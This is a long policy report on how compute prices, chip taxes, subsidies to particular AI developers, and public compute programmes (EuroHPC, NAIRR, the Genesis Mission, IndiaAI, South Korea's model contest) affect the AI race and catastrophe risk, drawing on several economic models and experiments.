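The oversight results and the small share of compute that goes to safety both make it more likely than not that θ exceeds α/β for the most serious risks. This suggests, with low confidence, that a general price rise would do some good and a general subsidy some harm. Jensen reaches a similar practical judgement in the summary, where changing prices alone does not look especially promising and payments that depend on passing a safety audit are probably much better.

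### Taxing chips to pay for safety

A tax produces revenue as well as a higher price, and a government could spend that revenue on safety research. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, raises this possibility in the last line of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In the paper, he mainly calculates how much income a society should give up to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone.

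American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than US annual output per person. Jones then accounts for the possibility that spending may remove only part of the risk. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in about one third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

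In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and again suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. That sum is about 42 percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026, according to an estimate in Charles Fitzgerald's tally. Even if all of that investment were taxable and total spending, including the tax, stayed the same, the tax would have to add about 74 percent to the price of everything the companies buy to raise that much. Jones's calculation supports spending the money, but it includes no chip tax and no competing developers, so it does not show that chips are the right thing to tax.

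In the three-developer example of the plain contest, a tax of $2 per chip-hour doubles the price to $4, and together the developers buy 15 billion fewer chip-hours. The tax raises $30 billion. If the government spends this on compute for safety research at the untaxed price of $2, it gets 15 billion chip-hours, the same amount the developers gave up. Suppliers sell as much as before, so they have no reason to lower their prices, and the developers bear the full tax. If the government spent the money on salaries instead, demand for chips would fall and suppliers would absorb part of the tax.

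The research would help whatever the size of the safety tax, provided that developers use it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, shared safety methods raise A, the productivity of safety work. In the worked case, raising A by 19 percent without changing the price of compute increases the chance of no disaster from 64 percent to 66 percent if θ is 1.5 and to 67 percent if θ is 0.5. It also speeds development slightly, because a safer prize is worth more. If the government pays for the research by doubling the price of compute, the chance of no disaster reaches 68 percent if θ is 1.5. It stays at 64 percent if θ is 0.5, because the research only offsets the harm from the higher price.

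Gan gives another reason not to expect too much from safety spending while the race continues. In the scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, requiring every company to use a quarter of its compute for safety lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent. In Gan's study of a single developer, moving compute from customers to safety at a constant rate reduces the same 75 percent risk to 57.7 percent. Concentrating the safety work early reduces it to 51.0 percent with the same loss to customers, so a government that taxes chips would do better to spend the revenue immediately than to build up a fund. All these percentages follow from one assumed scenario, so comparing them is more informative than taking any one of them alone.

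A tax on performance compute alone would avoid the dependence on α/β. It would discourage performance without making safety work more expensive, so in the worked case it improves safety for any positive θ. Doubling only the price of performance compute raises the chance of no disaster from 64 percent to 70 percent if θ is 1.5 and to 67 percent if θ is 0.5. However, the two kinds of compute are hard to tell apart. Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool, and some safety research also makes models more capable. Developers would also have a strong reason to label as much work as possible as safety work.

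### When developers disagree about the risk

Economists often recommend taxing a company for the harm it causes to others. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026; first circulated in 2023) shows why this can fail for AI. In the paper's model, a developer decides how widely to release a system whose harms are uncertain. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, a tax equal to the harm that actually occurs leads the developer to the right choice.

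The tax fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a release would earn $5 billion, the regulator expects it to cause $10 billion of harm and the developer expects $2 billion. The developer will go ahead because it expects to pay only $2 billion in tax. An earlier version of the paper adds that limited liability weakens such taxes, since a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

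The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. In this example, a $10 billion charge would stop the release. But to set the right charge in general, the regulator has to know what the developer believes. An optimistic developer is too eager to release because it underestimates the harm it would suffer itself and expects an early release to show that the system is safe. The charge has to correct for both errors. More pessimistic developers would pay less, so every developer would have a reason to exaggerate its fears. To avoid this problem, Guerreiro and colleagues propose requiring a trial with a limited number of users when the risk is uncertain. The regulator would then decide whether to allow a wider release.

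This objection applies only partly to a chip tax. A developer pays for chips when it buys or rents them, whatever it believes about disasters and whether or not it could afford the damage. But its beliefs still affect how it responds. A developer that thinks safety is easy will buy little safety compute at any price. It also pays the same tax per chip-hour as a rival that takes the danger seriously.

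## Predicting the effect of favouring one developer or adding new ones

A government can discount compute for one company, as cloud providers already do for favoured partners, or pay for a new developer to join the race. Such measures change who is ahead and by how much, and rivals respond to that as well as to their own costs.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of research in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which showed how the value of arriving first can weaken developers' incentive to be safe. Their model and several later ones took each developer's capability as given. Jensen and colleagues let developers buy capability with compute, so their model can also predict the effect of a government subsidy to one developer.

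### A discount for one developer

Jensen and colleagues state in their Claim 2 that a government can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as it likes by making compute cheap enough for one developer without changing the price its rivals pay. If the discount is so large that the rivals can hardly compete, the favoured developer no longer has to concentrate on performance and can use its cheap compute to become very safe.

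A modest discount can do the opposite. To see why, return to the worked case with two developers, in which a disaster costs a developer only the prize. If developer i pays its own price rᵢ and has a chance qᵢ of winning, its best choices satisfy:

**rᵢ · Xₛᵢ = σqᵢ ÷ (2(1 + sᵢ))**

**rᵢ · Xₚᵢ = σqᵢ(1 − qᵢ − θ ÷ (1 + sᵢ)) ÷ 2**

The table shows the results of solving these numerically for both developers at once, with θ at 1.5 and a 64 percent chance of no disaster when prices are equal.

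| Favoured developer's price | Favoured developer causes no disaster | Rival causes no disaster | No disaster at all | Favoured developer's performance | Cost to government, as share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as rival's | 80% | 80% | 64.0% | – | 0% |
| Half | 80% | 79% | 63.3% | +28% | 6% |
| One tenth | 82% | 77% | 63.2% | +107% | 46% |
| One hundredth | 87% | 76% | 65.5% | +247% | 380% |

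Lowering one developer's compute price makes that developer safer but its rival more dangerous. The rival keeps its performance within 4 percent of its starting level and cuts its safety compute, because its smaller chance of winning gives it less reason to protect the prize. The added danger from the rival outweighs the favoured developer's safety gain unless the discount is very large.

At a hundredth of the normal price, the favoured developer uses about 60 times as much compute, and the government pays nearly four times what the prize is worth to raise the chance of no disaster by 1.5 percentage points. The chance also rises slowly as the price falls if a disaster costs each developer as much as the prize is worth. In one such case, the same discount raises it only from 87 to 90 percent. Claim 2 describes a limit that no realistic subsidy comes near. Even halving OpenAI's price would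 cost $25 billion a year at its planned 2026 spending, assuming the company bought no extra compute.

The effect of a modest discount depends on the safety tax, much as the effect of a general price cut does. With θ at 0.5, halving one developer's price raises the chance of no disaster from 64 to about 65.5 percent, and halving both developers' prices raises it to 67 percent.

Claim 2 also assumes that a disaster harms developers in some way beyond losing them the prize. Otherwise, a rival with almost no chance of winning has almost no reason to pay for safety, and if the safety tax is low, that rival becomes more dangerous the further it falls behind.

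The claim also depends on a fixed prize. In the model, performance determines who wins but not how much the winner gets, so a developer that is certain to win gains nothing from a better system and can turn to safety. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim does not strictly hold if developers value advanced AI for its own sake or want it sooner. This is a serious limitation, because a company with no rivals would still earn more from a model that could do more of its customers' work. A government that gave one company an unbeatable lead would be relying on that company to stop pushing for performance.

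### The stronger developer or the more cautious one

If a government can afford only a modest subsidy, it may want to give it to whichever developer will use it most safely. One candidate is the more productive developer, meaning the one that gets more performance from the same compute (a higher B in the model). Under Claim 3, the answer depends on θ and on who can cause a disaster:

| Who can cause a disaster | Low θ | High θ |
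|---|---|---|
| Any developer | Subsidise the less productive one | Subsidise the more productive one |
| Only the winner | Subsidise the more productive one if θ is above −1 | Subsidise the more productive one |

When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Helping the stronger one widens the gap between them, and the weaker one skimps on safety to keep up. This matters most when a losing developer can still cause a disaster. When θ is high, neither developer wants to spend much on safety. A wider gap then eases the competitive pressure on the stronger developer somewhat, while the weaker one would skimp on safety with or without a subsidy.

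The table compares subsidising one developer with subsidising the other, so it does not show whether either is better than no subsidy. Jensen and colleagues give an example in which one developer is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the recipient's price. When θ is moderately high, subsidising only the stronger developer gives the safest outcome. When θ is higher still, this is still safer than subsidising the weaker developer or both, but giving no subsidy is safest.

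This goes against a common instinct in competition policy to help the runner-up catch the leader. The danger of a close race may also depend on when it happens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that two firms with equal capabilities both pause when they are only slightly beyond the level that current safety methods can handle, and race when they are further beyond it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, there is still a range in which they race. In this model, creating a close rival is riskier late in the race than early on.

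The other candidate for a subsidy is the more cautious developer, which in Claim 4 means the one that believes safety is hard to achieve (a low A). If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, subsidising the cautious one is safer. A developer that thinks safety is very easy will spend little on it, so subsidising that developer makes a careless winner more likely.

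If the developers disagree only somewhat, it may be safer to subsidise the less cautious one. The rule also fails if any developer, not just the winner, can cause a disaster, probably because the careless developer is still dangerous when it loses and may become more so if the subsidy leaves it behind.

The advice can reverse when both developers agree on how hard safety is, but one fears a disaster more because it would lose more from one (a higher d). Jensen and colleagues find that under many assumptions it is then safer to subsidise the less fearful developer, which reacts more strongly to competition. If the more fearful developer receives the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the more fearful developer may be unable to make up for this. If the less fearful developer receives the subsidy, its lead lets it be safer, while the more fearful developer gives up little safety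 even though it is behind.

When any developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, subsidising the more fearful developer is always the worse of the two choices. At higher θ, either choice can be better. Subsidising the fearful developer tends to be better if safety work is productive but gains little from extra compute, or if compute is already expensive.

The developers in the model want to win and value safety only because they would lose the prize or more in a disaster, so none of this applies to a developer that cares about safety for its own sake. A government would find it very hard to tell developers' motives apart. A company that believes safety is difficult, one that fears disaster and one that simply wants public support could all issue the same warnings, so such warnings are a weak reason to give a company cheap compute.

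### More developers sharing the same chips

A government may instead want more developers, for example because it distrusts a market with only a few. The effect on the race depends on where the newcomers' compute comes from. Judging by the elasticities in 2026, most of it comes from other users during a shortage, so the developers are dividing a nearly fixed supply.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this case. Firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe once built. The paper calls the chance of such a catastrophe, given that AGI is built, "conditional doom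 risk".

Splitting the same total compute among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A programme that took chips from two leading developers to create a third would therefore speed up the race and make it less safe.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower conditional risk, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Firms expect to gain from AGI in markets below that size, while in larger markets they expect to lose from it and race anyway.

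It may seem odd that a firm would race towards something it expects to harm it. Suppose that the prize is worth 100, there is a 40 percent chance of disaster, and a disaster costs every firm 50 whether or not it took part. With n equal firms, each can expect (60 ÷ n) − 20. This is +10 with two firms, zero with three and −8 with five. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −20, because it still suffers from the disaster and has no chance at the prize. All five keep racing, although each would be better off if nobody did. (These invented numbers keep the risk constant, whereas in the paper it rises with the number of firms.)

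UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's three economists work, reports that extra resources can make AI safer when there are few firms, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on capability, but make it more dangerous when there are many. More compute per firm therefore brings AGI forward in both cases, but can lower the conditional risk only in a market with few competitors.

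The same result implies that "resource regulation", such as a limit on compute per firm, would slow the race whatever the number of firms. In a crowded market it should also lower the conditional risk, but in a market with few firms it may take away compute that would have gone to safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain. Jensen and colleagues mention a way to reduce the number of competitors without a merger or a ban. In a model by Stafford and Trager, a leader that is far enough ahead will share some of its technology if the laggard agrees to leave the race. Either approach would concentrate power in fewer companies, a drawback that the race models leave out.

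Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that "cautious public entry", in which a government starts its own AGI project and puts safety before speed, can improve outcomes in some circumstances. The project offers a safer route to AGI, and private firms respond by becoming more cautious. They do the same when a rival firm credibly commits to going slower, because they then have less to fear from slowing down. A public project that promised caution but later joined the race would be one more competitor for the same pool of resources.

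Under Claim 1, a government should measure the safety tax before it makes compute cheaper for everyone, whereas in this work's AGI race it should measure the number of competing firms. The number of firms is much easier to observe, but nobody has estimated the critical number for the real market, so a government cannot yet tell whether the number of leading developers is above or below it.

### More developers with chips of their own

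Gan studies a different case, in which a new developer brings its own compute and takes none from the others. This is closer to what happens when a government or rich investor pays for data centres that would not otherwise exist.

The model covers the "takeoff period", in which AI comes to surpass top human experts. The period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and progress then accelerates because the AI systems help with the research. The second half of the progress carries three quarters of the danger and takes about three months at full speed, compared with about 15 months for the first half.

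Each company, or lab, decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and each lab's chance of winning depends on when it finishes relative to the others. A one-year lead over a given rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

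In the baseline, delay lowers the total danger, but a lab accepts a further month of it only if the reduction is large enough. With N labs, the required reduction in cumulative hazard (the total danger added up over the period) is:

**Nδ + κ(N − 1)π**

Here δ is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab dislikes waiting. κ measures how much finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

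With three labs and Gan's numbers, a lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points a month, which has three parts:

- Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, and this part would remain under a common rule for all labs.
- Another 0.5 points come from the shared hazard. When one of three labs speeds up, it adds only a third of the danger that all three would add together, but it gets the full benefit of finishing sooner.
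- The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, because each month of delay makes a rival more likely to win.

Gan removes the two forces one at a time to find out which matters more. With both in place, the three racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the best common rule, it is 6 percent. If finishing early no longer helps a lab win, each lab cuts its research share to 0.33 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the best common rule. If each lab instead takes full account of the danger its own research adds, but the contest remains, the research share falls to 3.1 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent.

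The contest's share of the gap thus depends on the order of removal. It is 91 percent if the contest is removed first, 39 percent if it is removed second, and 65 percent on average. In a version where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent, and the shared hazard matters slightly more than the contest. These labs race at full speed only when both forces are present, so a policy that substantially weakened either one would slow them.

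Adding labs strengthens both forces:

| Number of racing labs | Reduction in danger a lab requires for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 points | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a third lab affects risk much more than adding a fourth, partly because four labs already devote the maximum possible share of their compute to research. With 5 percent reserved for safety, they have none left for customers. Real companies would not do this because they need the income, but labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race.

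The inputs are illustrative judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are sensitive to how decisive the contest is, which Gan fitted to that speed. If the contest is half as decisive, three labs spend 8 percent on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, the three labs behave like four. The direction of the effect is more credible than the size of the jump, from 11 to 50 percent.

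Adding labs could speed up the race or slow it down. The baseline assumes that the total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are, so each new lab reduces the danger from the others. This isolates the effect of competition but is a strange assumption about real AI systems. In an alternative version, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, and beyond three labs, each may do less capability research as more join. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, so the conclusion that more racing labs increase risk is more robust than the conclusion that they speed up the race.

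Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both find that a new racing developer adds risk, although one paper assumes that it takes chips from its rivals and the other assumes that it brings its own.

In Gan's model, making an existing competitor cautious lowers the chance of catastrophe, but adding a cautious newcomer to a two-lab race raises it slightly. If one of three racing labs cuts its research to the level of the best common rule, the other two slow down from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. With only two labs racing, the chance is 53 percent. The comparison is rough because it depends on the baseline's assumption about how danger divides among the labs and leaves out any safety knowledge the newcomer might share.

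Publishing research could change the result much more. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of any progress it caused. In Gan's model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule, regardless of how many there are. In practice, publication would achieve less because labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they released.

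Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that decide when to deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. An advantage for the first firm to deploy can cause a race to the bottom, especially if the firms use similar technology. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. A subsidy for a newcomer could be useful in that situation. There is little visible sign of such waiting among the leading developers in 2026, although it may be common among the companies that use their models.

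### Experiments on falling behind

These predictions all assume that developers calculate their best response. Favouring one developer leaves the others behind, so it would help to know how people behave when losing a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with pairs of participants who repeatedly chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development.

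A Safe choice moved a participant forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. At the 90 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 45 percent chance of losing everything.

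The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which the researchers ran after seeing these results. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice. The odds of one were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

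The evidence on race position is weaker. When both participants had just played Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but when the analysis left out participants' first choices, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. Some participants who fell behind seemed to take more risks, but copying an opponent's risky move was the clearer pattern.

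The experiment also differs from the race models because a setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Every pair competed under the same rules, so we cannot tell from the results whether competition itself makes people act less safely. And the participants were individuals playing for modest stakes, while developers are companies with boards, investors and safety teams.

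In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared 60 sequences of play from each model with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time.

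The effect of falling behind was inconsistent. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the researchers told it to play an executive who liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, with 63 percent when it was leading and 50 percent when it was last. The models' rate of Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew.

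Some of the models probably did not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for companies when predicting the effect of a subsidy. The human experiment is better evidence, but it only modestly supports the idea that a developer will cut safety because a rival has pulled ahead.

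### Deciding whom to favour

A government that is considering support for particular developers can work through the following steps.

1. **Find out where the compute will come from.** If other leading developers will lose chips, the measure divides a fixed pool, and a new racing developer is likely to increase both speed and risk. If the chips are new, expect more total risk but be less sure about speed.
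2. **Compare the discount with what the developer already spends.** Unless it would leave every serious rival unable to compete, including foreign ones, disregard Claim 2 and treat the discount as modest.
3. **Decide which danger matters and estimate its safety tax.** If θ is probably well above α/β, favour nobody on safety grounds. If the government will support someone anyway, for instance to keep a national lead, the most productive developer is the less harmful choice. If θ is low, cheaper compute for several developers is better than a discount for one. If only one can have it and losing developers can also cause a disaster, choose a weaker one.
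4. **Count the developers that are really racing.** Support for all of them is easier to defend when there are two or three than when there are six, although the critical number is unknown.
5. **Do not pay for caution without knowing what kind it is.** A cautious developer is a good choice if it thinks safety is much harder than its rivals do and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it merely fears disaster more, the subsidy may make its rivals more dangerous.
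6. **Ask what would stop a new developer from racing.** If the answer is only its stated intentions, treat it as another competitor. Converting an existing developer to a slower pace is likely to do more good than adding a cautious one.

Suppose a government has $5 billion a year to reduce the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI, and it considers subsidising OpenAI's compute. That sum would have covered 10 percent of OpenAI's compute bill in 2026, which is far too little to end the competition. The evidence on oversight suggests that θ is high for this danger, so the subsidy would probably speed up OpenAI and make the outcome slightly less safe. Using the money to set up a new competitor would probably be worse. On safety grounds, the government should give neither OpenAI nor a new developer cheaper compute unless it can control how they use it.

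## Running public clusters and compute credits

Most governments that pay for AI compute give it to scientists, students and smaller firms. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses "public compute" to mean any scheme in which government money gives particular groups access to computing power. The government has to decide whether to own the chips, rent them or issue credits. It also has to decide who is eligible, what to charge, how to choose among applicants, and whether to spread the compute across many users or concentrate it on a few.

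### Own, rent or issue credits

A government that owns chips pays for them even when they sit idle. If it rents, it can pay only for the hours it needs, but it also pays the owner's margin. The cheaper choice depends on how busy the chips would be:

**break-even use = hourly cost of owning ÷ hourly rent**

At 2026 server prices, an hour on a recent Nvidia chip costs a large cloud company about $2.55. If a government could match that, owning chips would be cheaper than renting a B300 at $7.19 per hour as long as the government kept its chips busy more than 35 percent of the time. If it could instead rent at $3 per hour on a long contract, it would have to keep its chips busy 85 percent of the time for owning to be worthwhile. Most governments pay more to build than Amazon or Google, so the real thresholds are probably higher.

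European governments mostly own their public compute. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which European countries share supercomputers, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025). In late 2024 the EU added "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with support for local AI firms. It planned 15 of them by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. The European Commission later planned larger "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips per site. The UK built its own AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol that opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips comparable to the H100.

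India does the opposite. Private suppliers own the chips, and the government pays part of the user's bill.

Chinese cities have opened more than 30 computing centres for AI. Huawei and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory lead a national network meant to make compute a utility, like water or electricity, that researchers pay to use. Some cities also subsidise firms directly. Beijing has committed 100 million RMB a year (about $14 million) to firms that offer services based on large models, and Qian and colleagues list similar schemes in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 per hour, Beijing's annual commitment would rent about 700 H100s for a year.

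The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It offers time on federal supercomputers, along with cloud credits and other resources donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to run NAIRR, but Congress has still not made NAIRR permanent, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

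Davies and Vipra see a typical weakness in each arrangement. General-purpose supercomputers can spread money too thinly over different kinds of computing. Public clusters built for AI may strengthen existing monopolies unless the government also acts on the market. Nobody has tried networks of small data centres at very large scale. Vouchers are the quickest to start, since the chips already exist, but they may simply subsidise the incumbents that own those chips.

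### Credits for the Genesis Mission

The United States made its largest commitment to credits in October 2026. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, and the Department of Energy oversees it. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) added more than $800 million from outside partners, partly in compute credits.

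Eleven companies then pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources, which the White House announced on 8 October in *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The other six companies pledged smaller amounts.

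None of this is cash, and the fact sheet gives no delivery period, no division among agencies and no method for valuing the credits, as the news site The Vanguard USA points out. The method matters because a $150 million credit covers 75 million chip-hours if the company charges $2 for each, the cost in Epoch AI's model, but only 21 million at the B300's rental price of $7.19.

The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge* notes that it is unclear how the companies will set capacity aside for science when customers will pay high prices for it. A company that has sold all its capacity loses income on every hour it donates, so it has a reason to deliver late or to offer its older chips. Amazon Web Services has given more detail than the fact sheet, saying it will award up to $50 million in credits over three years to research teams that submit proposals.

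Credits are cheap for a government and require no construction. But the donor can decide what to give and when, unless the agreement fixes the chip type, number of hours and delivery dates.

### Users and prices

Nagar and Eaves argue that people who create public goods, such as scientific knowledge and open-source software, should get priority. Others can use these goods without paying, so the people who produce them rarely earn enough to buy the compute they need. Start-ups can raise that money from investors, at least in the United States.

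Public compute programmes usually admit both researchers and companies. NAIRR serves researchers, teachers, students, non-profit organisations and some small businesses. EuroHPC charges researchers nothing and also accepts companies, provided they publish their results. The publication requirement seems sensible for free compute, because a company that wants to keep its results private can rent chips elsewhere.

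The IndiaAI Mission offers start-ups, small firms, universities and public agencies more than 38,000 chips at a low price, around ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) per hour, according to Singh in *India's AI compute race*. Competitive bidding among suppliers set the price. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant Singh interviewed, says vouchers typically cover 40 to 60 percent of the cost and users pay the rest.

If ₹65 is the user's share, the government adds between ₹43 and ₹98 per chip-hour. Keeping 38,000 chips in use all year would then cost it roughly ₹1,400 to ₹3,300 crore (a crore is 10 million). The mission has just over ₹10,000 crore and devotes nearly half to compute, which would last one and a half to three and a half years. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research and development body at the Indian Institute of Science, says developers of large models need commitments over several years. This budget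 would not cover many such commitments at full use.

A low price also changes who applies. Kate estimates that more than 60 percent of the start-ups that ask for chips want them for inference, typically to run chatbots for customers. Training still uses about 80 percent of the chip hours, because a few long training runs use more than many small services do. A government that subsidises inference pays part of a firm's running costs. If the firm has set its own prices on that basis, it is in trouble when the subsidy ends. Subsidising a single training run carries less of this risk, because the firm keeps the trained model.

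### Choosing among applicants

When compute is free or very cheap, more people want it than can have it, so a programme needs another way to choose.

The simplest way to allocate public compute is first come, first served, but Subbarao argues that this favours institutions that already have staff who write proposals. He would instead use tiers. Researchers in areas such as safety and Indian languages would get a basic allowance with little paperwork, and start-ups with products of public value would get a first allocation, then more if they showed results. India already examines larger requests more closely.

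Reviewing proposals works better for large grants, but it is slow and rejects most applicants. In its first round of awards, the Genesis Mission chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or fewer than 6 percent, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The rules also affected who won. Large teams had to include a private partner, and companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits among participants in the winning teams, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

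A programme also has to choose how widely to spread its chips. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, wants India to give its subsidised chips to "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much in building frontier models. Nagar and Eaves estimated the capacity of NAIRR's pilot at roughly 5,000 H100s. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects, and if 800 ran at once, each would have about six chips. If one project had all 5,000 for 90 days, it would get 10.8 million chip-hours, half as many as the 10,000-chip training run in this report's opening example.

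So even if one American university project got the whole pool, it would not match a leading developer, and the other 799 projects would get nothing. India's pool is larger but would be hard to concentrate. The chips belong to different suppliers, and Subbarao says that a major part of them suits inference better than frontier training. For these pools, spreading compute fairly widely is the better choice. Concentration makes more sense for a government that wants a national model and can put tens of thousands of matching chips in one place.

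Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, accepts that the agency cannot afford compute at "the very highest end". In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, she explains that it instead aims for broad access one level down, close enough to the top that researchers can test an idea before someone tries it at full scale.

NSF is also spreading compute geographically. It has announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs, in which states, universities, companies and charities pool money for shared machines. NSF's own money goes to coordination and training, so the hubs will be only as large as their partners can afford. California's CalCompute, a proposed cluster for start-ups and researchers, is at an earlier stage. The bill behind it, SB 53, set up a group to study the idea but did not set the cluster's size.

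### South Korea's contest

South Korea allocates compute through an elimination contest, which it launched in June 2025 to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. The state lends chips to competing teams, scores their models and removes the weakest. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

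The government started with five teams. In January 2026 it removed the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI and added a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a gap. In August it removed Motif too, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

The survivors receive more compute in each round. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports support of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) quotes an official who puts the six-month rental cost at about 40 billion won per team. The 1,000 chips must be for each team, because the cost then works out to just under $7 per chip-hour, close to market rents. If the three teams shared them, it would be about $20.

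The August round shows how much the scoring rules matter. Benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31). Motif still came last overall and filed an objection asking the ministry to publish detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

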